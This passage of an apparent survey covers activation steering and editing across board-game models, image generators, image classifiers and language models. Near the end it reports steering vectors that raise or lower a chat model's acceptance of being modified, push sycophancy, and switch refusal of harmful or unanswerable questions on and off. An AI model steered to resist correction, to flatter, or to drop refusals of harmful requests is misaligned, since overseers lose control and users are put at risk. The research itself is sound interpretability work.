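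That conclusion is too broad, because their probes read only the last layer, and no later layer can use a board stored there. Karvonen's results fit this explanation. In the smaller model, editing only the last layer gave 42.5% legal moves, about the same as no edit, while editing the best single layer gave 85.5%. The nearly perpendicular directions in the last layer are therefore weak evidence about the middle layers.

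Their analysis of the illegal moves is harder to dismiss. In the models trained on the largest datasets, only 2–19% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. The networks usually contained enough correct information to rule the move out, but made it anyway. Editing the middle layers of these models would show whether they use this information only part of the time or hardly at all.

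### How much the known board helps

The low error counts in Othello show that a probe's direction can be precise enough to change one square and little else that affects legal moves. But a board makes this unusually easy because each square has only a few possible states. An edit only has to push the activation far enough for later layers to treat the disc as white, and pushing it too far doesn't raise the error count as long as the right moves still rank highest.

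The strength of the edit still matters. Karvonen raised the success rate of piece deletion to about 98% by searching in each position for a strength that worked. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* that the strength should fall exponentially as the list of moves gets longer.

Exact labels also help, but correct labels can still describe the board in the wrong terms for a linear probe, as "black" and "white" did. Player skill is continuous, with no list of correct moves for each level. The win rate shows whether an edit made the model stronger or weaker, but not whether it changed which openings the model plays or how often it gives up pieces.

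## Image generators: difference vectors, learned boundaries and single channels

Researchers judge edits to image generators by eye, or with classifiers that recognise attributes such as glasses and grey hair, because no rule determines how a particular face should look with glasses. In a board game, by contrast, the rules determine which moves should be legal after an edit.

The generators in the early studies turn a latent code, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the code is random, and the generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Other systems include an encoder, which computes a code from a photograph. The code enters at the start of the generator, so an edit to it can affect anything in the picture.

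### Subtracting the average face

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained an encoder and a generator on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities labeled for 40 attributes. They didn't use the labels in training, but used them afterward to separate the faces with glasses from those without. The two groups were not matched. They subtracted the average code of all the faces without glasses from the average code of all the faces with glasses, which gave what is now called a difference vector. Adding this vector to another face's code produced an image of that person wearing glasses.

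Larsen and colleagues judged the results by eye. When they added a fringe, its colour and texture matched the person's hair. But the edits also tied being a man to having a moustache, because the two go together in the photographs. They warned that the method would have trouble with attributes as closely linked as lipstick and heavy make-up.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into the same problem with an online service that added and removed smiles. Removing a smile also made the face look more male. Men make up about 35% of the smiling faces in CelebA and 48% of the others. If c is the effect of smiling on the code and q is the effect of being male, the smile vector is therefore

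v = c + (0.35 − 0.48)q = c − 0.13q.

Subtracting the smile vector v removes the smile and adds 13% of the male effect. White removed the male effect by repeating some of the images until the smiling and unsmiling sets had the same share of men. The same method separated smiling from having an open mouth, which is much more strongly linked to smiling than sex is. Of the smiling faces, 75% have open mouths, compared with 23% of the unsmiling faces, so an uncorrected smile vector contains about half the effect of opening the mouth.

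Balancing requires a label for the unwanted attribute. Subtracting a blur vector computed from CelebA's blurriness labels sharpened pictures but also brightened them. White suspected that people are quicker to call a dark photograph blurry, but CelebA has no label for brightness. So White applied a blur filter to a large set of photographs and subtracted the average code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. The resulting vector removed blur without brightening the pictures. The matched pairs were easy to make because a filter can blur any photograph, but this approach would not work for glasses, which a filter could not add to a face.

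### Learning a boundary between faces with and without glasses

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, replaced the subtraction with a classifier, and called their method InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with a network called Progressive GAN and scored each face for glasses with a separate image classifier. They kept the codes of the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and used 70% of them to train a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two classes. If n is the unit vector at right angles to this boundary, the edit to a code z is

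z′ = z + αn.

This direction comes from a probe, although the probe reads the generator's input rather than a later layer. The probe correctly classified 95.6% of the held-out extreme codes and 80.1% of the 480,000 others.

In this setting, a probe and a difference vector should point in nearly the same direction. The 512 numbers in the code are independent and have equal variance. The within-class covariance Σ differs from the identity matrix only along μ₁ − μ₀, so Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) points the same way as μ₁ − μ₀. The probe and the difference vector therefore match exactly for a linear discriminant fitted to all the codes, and approximately for a support vector machine fitted to the extremes. This makes InterFaceGAN's results on Progressive GAN weak evidence that learned boundaries are better than subtraction.

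The boundary also reflects correlations in the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. The glasses direction had a cosine of 0.52 with the male direction and 0.38 with the old direction, and adding glasses changed both gender and age. Shen and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the part of n that lies in the plane of the age and gender directions. Those two directions have a cosine of 0.49 with each other. Together with the other two cosines, this means the corrected direction keeps about 84% of its length, so a step along it has to be about 19% longer to raise the glasses score by the same amount. In the examples they show, the faces gained glasses without changing age or gender.

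Large steps caused a different side effect. When an edit moved a code more than about 5 units from the boundary, the picture no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random codes lie that far out, so the generator had almost no training on them.

The correction didn't work in every network. StyleGAN, a later design, first converts z into a second list of numbers, w. In the space of w, moving along the direction for age also added glasses. The correction had almost nothing to subtract because the directions for age and glasses were already nearly at right angles. Even when two probes' directions are at right angles, an edit along one may still change the other attribute.

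### From units for objects to single style channels

*GAN Dissection* (2018), by David Bau and colleagues, used hand-designed edits. The researchers used a segmentation network, which labels the object at each place in a picture, to find units in Progressive GAN that correspond to particular objects. They then switched units off to test whether those units controlled the objects' presence. Shen and colleagues give sofas and televisions in generated living rooms as examples. To apply the same procedure to portraits, a researcher would look for units that are active where there are glasses, and switching them off might remove the glasses. To add glasses, the researcher would have to raise the units in the right cells of the grid, much as the maze researchers did with channel 55.

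Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found a simpler control in StyleGAN2. The network converts w into 9,088 style parameters, each of which scales one channel across the whole picture. 6,048 of them act on the channels that form the picture's content, and the other 3,040 act on the conversion to colour.

To find the parameters for glasses, one starts with examples of faces that have them. For each parameter, let δ be the difference between its value for one example and its average over all generated faces, divided by its standard deviation over those faces. The ranking score is

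θ = |mean of δ| / (standard deviation of δ),

with both taken over the examples. A parameter scores highly if faces with glasses shift it far and consistently. Wu and colleagues then looked at what each of the top 30 parameters did to the picture. Four of them added or removed glasses, and they ranked first, third, fourth and sixth.

The procedure uses the mean difference only to rank the parameters, and a person then selects one to edit. Wu and colleagues list gender, wrinkles and beards as attributes related to glasses, so adding the whole mean difference would probably change those too. Changing a parameter that controls only glasses does not affect them.

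It also needs fewer examples than a learned boundary. In a test on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples put a working parameter in the top five more than 92% of the time when the search covered only parameters that affect the relevant part of the face.

### Measuring what else changed

Wu and colleagues compared their method with a boundary of the kind described in *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a longer version of the earlier study, and with GANSpace. GANSpace finds the directions of greatest variation, and a person then has to work out what they do. For each picture, they adjusted the strength until every method had changed a classifier's score for the target attribute by the same amount, up to one standard deviation. They then measured how far the scores for the other attributes had moved, also in standard deviations, and called the average movement attribute dependency.

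The single parameter had the lowest attribute dependency for gender, grey hair and lipstick at every strength. It also did best when Wu and colleagues counted only the attribute that had changed most, and when they used a face-recognition network to measure how far the person's identity had shifted. They plot the scores as curves without stating values. The pictures show the same ranking. The boundary for grey hair added wrinkles, and the boundary for lipstick sometimes produced what looked like a different person.

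This comparison is fairer than most because it matches the intended effect, but it favours single parameters in two ways. A suitable parameter exists for all three attributes tested, which didn't include glasses, and the InterFaceGAN boundary was in the space of w, where the correction for correlated attributes fails. The classifiers can also be wrong. For example, the one for lipstick may miss it on a man. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring changes in the classifier's score instead of the score itself.

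Their wider search of 26 attributes found at least one single-parameter control for 16, including smiling, glasses, fringes, hats and earrings, although the earrings control also affected gender. It found none for the other ten, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Another method found parameters for two of these ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, so the search had missed them.

Editing a real photograph is harder, because someone must first find the style parameters that reproduce it. Optimising all of them freely gave the most accurate copy but the worst edits, with obvious artefacts. Wu and colleagues got better edits by starting from an encoder's estimate and refining it for only 50 steps, which probably kept the parameters close to values the generator normally uses.

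### Vectors that work in both text and pictures

Image-editing models have since made it possible to produce matched pictures for much more than blur. In October 2026, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues used such pictures to test whether a vector made from pictures can steer text, and the reverse (*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*). They studied UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Each model uses the same weights to generate text and pictures, and produces a picture as a sequence of tokens.

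For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of pictures. To make each picture pair, they generated one scene and prompted an editing model to change the concept in opposite directions while keeping everything else the same. They scaled the difference vector from each set to unit length and added multiples of it to the activations of the generated tokens.

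A language model then compared unlabeled steered and unsteered outputs for 20 prompts per concept. Its judgments agreed reasonably well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The success score is the share of correct choices, averaged over steering strengths. Recovery is the score of a vector from the other medium divided by that of a vector from the same medium. The table gives averages over models and early, middle and late layers, omitting cases where the vector from the same medium barely worked.

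| Concept | Text vector on pictures | Picture vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Old or young | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Dirty or clean | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Right or left | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Recovery can exceed 1 even when control is weak. In the middle layers, picture vectors scored 0.83 at steering pictures in UniAR, but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Text vectors easily matched those low scores, but they needed larger steps. Zeng and colleagues tested text vectors on pictures over a range of strengths 1.5 times as wide as the range for picture vectors in UniAR, and about three times as wide in the other two models.

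The failure on left and right may be partly because the researchers averaged each picture's activations over all its tokens and added the same vector everywhere, which discards most of the information about position. The cheese vector in the maze, by contrast, had a separate entry for every position. But picture vectors moved objects left or right with moderate success in UniAR, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

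Matched pairs don't prevent every side effect, because matching the inputs can't remove associations the model has learned. One vector came from English sentences and their French translations, so the two sets had the same content. Adding it to pictures in UniAR produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, but also made people look more feminine. The study's systematic checks were for fluent text and unbroken pictures, so they would miss this kind of change.

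The transfer is surprising because text and picture activations are far apart in these models. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy pictures is 53 times as far from the average for happy sentences as it is from the average for sad pictures. Subtracting within each medium cancels this gap, and the resulting text and picture vectors for happiness have a cosine of 0.47. Transfer can work even without similar directions, since the two vectors for size had a cosine of about zero and the text vector still recovered 73% of the effect on pictures.

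### A contrast between high and low activations

Gu, Beattie and colleagues reported a much worse result for a difference vector in *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026). They used DINOv3, a vision encoder that turns a picture into activations for other networks to use. They edited these activations, and a separate decoder turned the edited activations back into a picture so that they could see what had changed.

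DINOv3 has one token for each small patch of the picture and another that summarises the whole. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the patches and one on the summary. They then tried to change a chosen summary feature by editing the patches, since the decoder can't read the summary token. They compared three directions:

- The contrastive mean is the average activation of samples in which the target feature is high, minus the average for samples in which it is low.
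- The dense gradient is the change to the patches that most increases the target feature, to a first approximation.
- The sparse direction approximates this gradient with selected patch features. The method picks those that are both active in the picture and influential on the target, and combines their decoder directions.

After each edit, Gu and colleagues decoded the picture, ran the encoder on it again and measured the target feature. They define selectivity as the change in the target divided by the average change in the other summary features. The contrastive mean barely changed the target, and its selectivity stayed close to 1, meaning it changed the target about as much as it changed the other features on average. When the sparse direction included at least 32 patch features, it was more selective than the dense gradient.

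At the stronger of two settings, a sparse direction made from 256 features raised the target by 33.9 in the decoded pictures, while the dense gradient lowered it by 18.5. Inside the encoder, the gradient had raised the target by 342.5, compared with 99.8 for the sparse direction, but it had pushed the activations so far that the picture collapsed.

The contrastive mean was computed from unmatched photographs, so its failure doesn't count against matched pairs. A matched pair for a feature that responds to white tail feathers would show the same bird twice, with only the tail recoloured. Sorting photographs by the feature's activation gives different birds, which may also differ in species, pose and background. In one of the researchers' examples, someone looking at the pictures with the highest activations could have thought the feature represented tail pose or flight, when it actually controlled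 how white the tail was. For another test, the researchers had collected pairs of similar pictures with very different activations. A vector computed from those pairs would be a fairer comparison, though the pairs still wouldn't be perfectly matched.

The sparse direction also differs from an average over samples in two ways, because it uses selected features and is recomputed for every picture and patch. The average can't adapt to the picture, so some of the sparse direction's advantage may come from this flexibility rather than from feature selection. Selection does matter, though, because when the researchers ranked patch features by influence alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the region they were editing, and the edits became less selective.

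### When one channel is enough

A single channel works best when the network has one that controls the whole attribute and little else, as StyleGAN2 does for grey hair. In that case, a direction spread over many units usually also changes correlated attributes that the channel leaves alone. But the researcher still has to check what a highly ranked channel does. In DINOv3, the patch feature that ranked first for several summary features mainly marks the background, and editing it alone altered almost the entire picture.

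Some attributes have no such channel because they are combinations of simpler ones. Wu and colleagues found no channel for "young", but they did find separate ones for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, all of which go with age. Making someone look older therefore requires several changes. A direction for age makes them together, in proportions learned from the data. Someone who edits the channels individually can add the wrinkles and grey hair without the glasses.

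## Image classifiers: removing a misleading cue

An image classifier can reach the right answer by relying on a misleading cue, a feature that goes with that answer in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions one network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of skin photographs in which plasters appeared only next to harmless growths. Networks trained on these photographs treated a plaster as evidence against cancer.

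Retraining an image classifier on better pictures can stop it from relying on a misleading cue, but someone has to collect the pictures and pay for the training. A cheaper remedy is to find the cue's direction in the activations and project it out whenever the network runs. The classifier should then stop responding to the cue and still work on pictures that never contained it.

### Two estimates of the cue's direction

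Vision researchers traditionally used the weights of a linear probe as the concept activation vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replaced these weights with a pattern, in the sense that Haufe and colleagues gave the word. To compute this pattern-based vector, they reverse the probe's task and predict each unit's activation from the label t, which gives unit j the entry

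vⱼ = cov(hⱼ, t) / var(t).

When the label has only two values, as in "watermark" or "no watermark", this is the difference vector multiplied by a constant.

One of their examples shows why the reversal matters. Suppose the unit that carries the cue is rescaled so that its activations are 1,000 times as large. The pattern's entry for that unit also becomes 1,000 times as large, which is correct because the cue now moves the unit 1,000 times as far. The probe's weight for that unit shrinks to about a thousandth of its size, because a smaller weight now produces the same score. The probe's direction therefore turns away from the cue.

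To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to skin photographs, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed body parts in computer-generated birds. They defined the true direction for each picture as the activation with the change minus the activation without it. The pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at detecting the change.

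Bareeva and colleagues measured how much matched pairs help, using pictures of birds with an added green box. The difference vector had an average cosine of 0.56 with the true direction when they made it from ordinary pictures, and 0.82 when they made it from pictures with and without the box. The probe's weights scored only 0.04 and 0.10. This test favours the paired difference vector, because the vector is an average of the same kind of differences it is compared with. But the probe did badly even when it was trained on the same pairs.

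A more accurate direction can also cause a larger loss of accuracy on clean images. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty for being sensitive to the estimated direction. In ResNet18, the pattern-based vector raised accuracy on skin photographs with timestamps from 54% to 73%, while the vector from the support vector machine raised it to 59%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based vector and to 82% with the one from the support vector machine.

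### Damage and removal in SwordBench

The SwordBench benchmark, which Zaigrajew and colleagues published in May 2026, measures both effects for activation edits. It covers 16 ways of finding a direction and three pretrained vision networks (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). Each network turns an image into an activation h of 768 numbers, and a classifier with one or two layers uses h to assign a class. The edit projects a direction v out of h, giving h′.

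Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on pictures that don't contain the cue:

CD = accuracy on h − accuracy on h′.

Steering disparity requires the same pictures with and without the cue:

SD = (A_clean − A_edited) / (A_clean − A_cue).

Here A_clean is accuracy on the clean pictures, A_cue is accuracy once the cue is added, and A_edited is accuracy with both the cue and the edit. If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% and the edit brings it back to 85%, the disparity is 5/20 = 0.25. The disparity is 0 if the edit restores all the lost accuracy, 1 if it restores none, and above 1 if it lowers accuracy further.

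The researchers could calculate disparity only for cues they had added themselves. For ordinary photographs, they measured the damage the edit did, but not whether it removed the cue's influence.

### Unmatched photographs favour the support vector machine

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the classifier had to tell men from women. Zaigrajew and colleagues projected out, one at a time, the other 39 labelled attributes, such as glasses and smiles. On ISIC, a dataset of skin photographs, the classifier had to tell harmless growths from malignant ones, and the cues were dark corners, hairs, gel bubbles and rulers. The photographs with and without each cue were not matched. The table shows the average collateral damage in percentage points.

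| Network | CelebA, difference vector | CelebA, support vector machine | ISIC, difference vector | ISIC, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 15.3 | 0.02 | 9.02 | 1.55 |
| CLIP | 17.6 | 0.20 | 4.36 | 4.14 |
| SigLIP | 11.3 | 0.32 | 7.70 | 1.67 |

The difference on CelebA is large in every network. The ISIC results are much less certain because they average only four cues, and the two methods did about equally well in CLIP. The researchers report these figures without a sign, so some of the changes on ISIC could be improvements.

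Moustaches show how a difference vector can do so much damage on CelebA. Almost everyone with a moustache in the training photographs is a man, compared with about 39% of the people without one. If c is the effect of a moustache and q is the effect of being male, the difference vector is roughly

v = c + (1.00 − 0.39)q ≈ c + 0.6q.

Projecting it out therefore removes much of the information the classifier needs to recognise men. The support vector machine has to separate men with moustaches from men without them, so it can't rely on q to the same extent.

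The choice of zero as the neutral value may add to the damage. Bareeva and colleagues use a version of projection, called P-ClArC, that moves the activation to the average for clean pictures:

h′ = h − [v · (h − m)]v,

where v has length 1 and m is the mean activation of pictures without the cue. If clean pictures usually have a large component along v, setting it to zero shifts all of them, and some may cross the boundary between classes. SwordBench doesn't include this version, so its results don't show how much of the 15.3 points comes from the direction and how much from the shift.

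### Watermarks favour the difference vector

For the watermark test, the researchers laid semi-transparent words over photographs from ten classes. During training, the words named the correct class, which encouraged the classifier to rely on them. The researchers then put "husky" on photographs of cats and "church" on photographs of goldfish. The words did not affect DINOv2, so only CLIP and SigLIP needed correcting.

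The directions come from pairs of the same photograph with and without the watermark. One of the methods, linear artificial tomography (LAT), scales each paired difference to the same length and takes the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them. The table gives the steering disparity. Its second column gives the number of test photographs, out of 50, that the classifier got wrong because of the watermark.

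| Network and watermark | Photographs lost | Difference vector | Main component of differences | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, "husky" on cats | 8 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| SigLIP, "church" on goldfish | 6 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| CLIP, "husky" on cats | 21 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| CLIP, "church" on goldfish | 12 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

In the first row, the difference vector leaves about one cat misclassified and the support vector machine about three. The gap between 0.11 and 0.04 amounts to less than one photograph. The CLIP results are better evidence because the watermark did more harm there. On cats, the support vector machine recovered about 4 of the 21 lost photographs, the difference vector recovered about 13, and the main component recovered all 21. Collateral damage was close to zero for all three methods in these tests.

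This ranking reverses the one on CelebA. The same reversal occurred in the earlier two-unit example, where the probe's direction was better at leaving the nuisance unchanged when the letters were unmatched, and the difference vector was better at removing the concept when they were matched.

### Balance matters more than pairing

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried unpaired inputs, in which the watermarked and clean photographs were different. The difference vector hardly changed, with disparities of 0.11 and 0.22 in SigLIP and 0.36 and 0.15 in CLIP. Both sets still came from the same ten classes, so the subjects of the photographs cancelled out on average. The main component became useless, with disparities from 1.3 to 3.6. The difference between a watermarked photograph of a pizza and a clean photograph of a tractor mostly reflects the change of subject, so the main component probably did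 too.

Using pairs from only the affected class, either cats or goldfish, reduced the support vector machine's disparity in all four tests, for example from 0.39 to 0.16 for cats in SigLIP and from 0.43 to 0.08 for goldfish in CLIP. A probe gives little weight to units that vary for other reasons, and there is less of this variation when every photograph shows a cat. The difference vector still did at least as well in all four tests.

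The Waterbirds dataset can be used to test balanced sets of images that aren't exact pairs. Its creators pasted land birds and water birds onto pictures of land and water, and the classifier has to identify the type of bird. To find the direction for a background, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared pictures of only one type of bird, so the direction couldn't pick up the difference between the types.

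| Network | Land, difference vector | Land, support vector machine | Water, difference vector | Water, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.38 | 5.63 | 1.93 | 4.73 |
| SigLIP | 6.73 | 11.6 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| DINOv2 | 4.52 | 2.55 | 1.69 | 1.00 |

The difference vector now causes less collateral damage than the support vector machine in two of the three networks, which supports the view that the damage on CelebA came largely from correlated attributes. But the smaller sets may have put the support vector machine at a disadvantage. They contained at most 184 pictures for one background and 56 for the other, and in the researchers' other tests, support vector machines kept improving as the number of examples approached 500, while difference vectors levelled off earlier.

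The datasets differ in the type of cue as well as in balance. A watermark is added to the image and leaves the cat visible, while a moustache is part of the face. SwordBench also edits only the final layer, so no later layer can restore the cue or amplify a side effect. A direction that works there may not work in a middle layer.

### Low damage with and without removal

A low damage score isn't enough to show that a method works. For example, one of the sparse autoencoder methods selects 16 features that help to detect the cue and combines them into one direction. On CelebA, this direction lowered accuracy by less than half a point in every network, but on the watermarks its disparity was between 0.60 and 0.75, so most of the cue's effect remained.

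Another method, AurA, did fairly well on both measures. It scores each unit by how well it alone detects the cue, drops the units whose activation doesn't tend to rise with the cue, and weights the others by their scores. Its average damage on CelebA was 0.62 points in DINOv2, 0.58 in CLIP and 0.24 in SigLIP. Its watermark disparity matched or beat the difference vector's in three of the four tests, but was much worse for goldfish in SigLIP, at 0.49. On ISIC, its damage was still between 2.8 and 6.1 points. A method can therefore avoid most of the difference vector's damage on CelebA and still remove the cue better than the support vector machine does.

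Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether removing backgrounds improves accuracy on CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs. Its training photographs show animals in their usual surroundings, and its test photographs show them elsewhere, such as polar bears on grass. They projected the backgrounds out of CLIP's activations and trained a new classifier on the result. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points with the support vector machine, 1.4 with the difference vector and 2.4 with AurA. They give no margin of error, and the gains are too close together to rank the methods without one.

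### Noise and blur

Nearly every method failed when the cue was damage to the picture itself. The researchers added speckled noise or a blur like frosted glass and tried to undo the effect by projecting out its direction. Disparities ranged from 0.82 to 1.15 for the difference vector and from 0.86 to 1.16 for the support vector machine. Both methods detected the damage almost perfectly, so they didn't fail for lack of information about the cue. Noise and blur probably destroy details that the classifier needs, which removing a direction can't restore.

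Zaigrajew and colleagues' detailed results contradict their statement that principal component analysis, which takes the direction of greatest variation in all the activations, achieves optimal disparity on these pictures. Its disparity ranged from 0.70 to 2.3 across the three networks and two kinds of damage. It had the lowest disparity in three of the six cases, but even its best result recovered only 30% of the lost accuracy. With noise in DINOv2, the edit more than doubled the accuracy loss.

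### Editing only the pictures that contain the cue

If the edit does most of its harm on clean pictures, one solution is to leave them unedited. Bareeva and colleagues call this reactive correction. The network first processes the picture normally. If a chosen condition holds, the software edits the activation and runs the remaining layers again. The condition can be that a classifier detects the cue, that the network predicts a class associated with the cue, or both.

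The second condition helps when a cue misleads the network about one class but is useful for another. In the paper's example, a network has learned to recognise horses by the hurdles they jump. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, so removing the hurdle direction from every picture could make zebras look like horses. Editing only when the network predicts "horse" avoids changing pictures it already recognises as zebras.

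The researchers tested this on skin photographs with plasters, skin markings and reflections as the cues. They used the P-ClArC projection and pattern-based vectors made from pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "conditional" means both conditions had to hold.

| Network | Clean, no edit | Clean, always edited | Clean, conditional | Reflection added, no edit | Reflection added, always edited | Reflection added, conditional |
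|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

Editing every picture did serious damage, even though the vectors came from pairs and the neutral value was the average for clean pictures. Pairing the pictures doesn't stop clean ones from varying along the difference vector. Pale skin and white patches also had high values along the direction for reflections, and a doctor might need that information.

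The condition almost completely prevented the edit from lowering accuracy on clean pictures. But it also prevented most of the benefit in VGG16, because the software often failed to apply the edit when it was needed. Using the predicted class alone gave VGG16 47.7% accuracy on pictures with reflections but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures to 78.2%.

Adding a condition also doesn't help when the direction is poor. In another test, the researchers trained networks to give the wrong answer whenever a green box appeared. Conditional editing raised ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 98.8% to 97.6%. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, projecting out the box's direction didn't help, whether the researchers edited every picture or only those that met the condition.

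SwordBench doesn't test conditional edits, which are applied only when a detector finds the cue, but their effect can be inferred from its definitions. SwordBench measures collateral damage only on pictures without the cue, so a perfect detector would reduce it to zero. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures, the damage could not exceed 5 points, whichever direction was used. The choice of direction would then depend mainly on how well it removes the cue, which favours a difference vector from balanced sets. A support vector machine could serve as the detector, since it was among the best at detecting the cue.

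Finding the cue is the harder part in practice. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start with a few known examples, score every picture by its activation along the cue's direction, and ask people to inspect the highest-scoring ones. They then correct the labels, fit the direction again and repeat. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for cues without using labels. It splits the activations into many candidate directions and uses gradients on a separate set of pictures to identify those that may represent a misleading cue.

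Delzer and Bender found that automatic labelling works poorly when the cue is complex or when very few pictures break the link between the cue and the class. They compared several corrections under these conditions, including projection applied to every picture. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which retrains the network on altered pictures that break the link. They didn't test conditional projection, so its advantage over retraining is untested under these conditions.

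### Switching off units by hand

SwordBench includes no hand-designed edit. The closest evidence comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). Researchers labelled the units of a skin-cancer classifier by what activates them, then switched off those associated with misleading cues such as rulers, plasters and red skin. Separately, they retrained the network on pictures with these cues added at random.

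Both approaches raised accuracy on clean pictures, most clearly for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But switching off the units made the network only slightly less sensitive to the cues, whereas retraining made it much less sensitive. With the units off, adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on harmless growths by more than 20 points. As with the CoinRun agent and its buzzsaws, the network may have other units that respond to the cue.

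These figures can't be compared with SwordBench's because the network, cues and measures all differ. For a direct test on the watermarked cats, researchers could look for units in SigLIP's final layer that respond to the word "husky", set them to their average values on clean photographs, and calculate both collateral damage and steering disparity. AurA's results suggest that choosing units one at a time can work, but AurA spreads its edit over many units with learned weights. Whether a few hand-picked units would be enough depends on whether SigLIP represents written words separately from the objects they name.

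## Language models that decline to answer: matched and unmatched prompts

Sentences are easier to match than photographs, because adding or removing one word can turn a question that a language model should answer into one it should decline. But researchers first steered language models with cruder contrasts, often a single pair of prompts.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition. For one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the result at the start of a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

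Another pair was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Prompts with such similar wording can still give poorly matched activations, because the method subtracts position by position and "do not" moves the rest of the second sentence two places along. At the fourth word, the vector is therefore the activation for "weddings" minus the activation for "talk".

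In a larger test on GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues made a steering vector by contrasting the word "weddings" with a blank. Adding it at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Steering toward a topic is easy because almost anything the model associates with the word will help. Behaviours such as honesty are harder, and a single pair gives no way to average out accidental differences between the prompts.

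*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses hundreds of pairs instead of one. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question and differs only in the answer letter at the end. In one question, the user asks the model to consent to being changed so that it speaks less formally. One copy ends with "A", which accepts the change, and the other with "B", which rejects it. The researchers subtract one copy's activations at the letter from the other's, average the differences over all the pairs, and add the result to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt.

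In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for accepting such changes raised the average probability of the accepting answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 new questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worked less well. Adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

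### Three reasons to decline a question

A model may have good reason to decline a question if the question is ambiguous, the model can't know the answer, or a helpful answer would be harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made a difference vector for each reason and tested whether matched prompts gave better vectors than unmatched ones. They count a request for clarification as declining, or abstaining.

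Itai and colleagues made the matched pairs by using a language model, Kimi-K3, to replace the decisive phrase in an existing question and leave the rest unchanged. They took the questions for the unmatched sets directly from existing collections.

| Reason to abstain | Question to decline | Matched question to answer | Source of unmatched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" | "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" | Ambiguous and clear questions from AmbigQA |
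| Unknown | "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" (an invented title) | "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" | FictionalQA and Natural Questions |
| Harmful | A request for help with something harmful | A request in the same form for help with an ordinary task | AdvBench and Alpaca |

They computed every vector from 64 pairs, scaled it to length 1, and added or subtracted multiples of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 at each layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers. The test used 128 further pairs for each reason. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, which gave two rates:

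- The abstention rate is the share of questions the model should decline that it does decline.
- The over-abstention rate is the share of questions it should answer that it declines.

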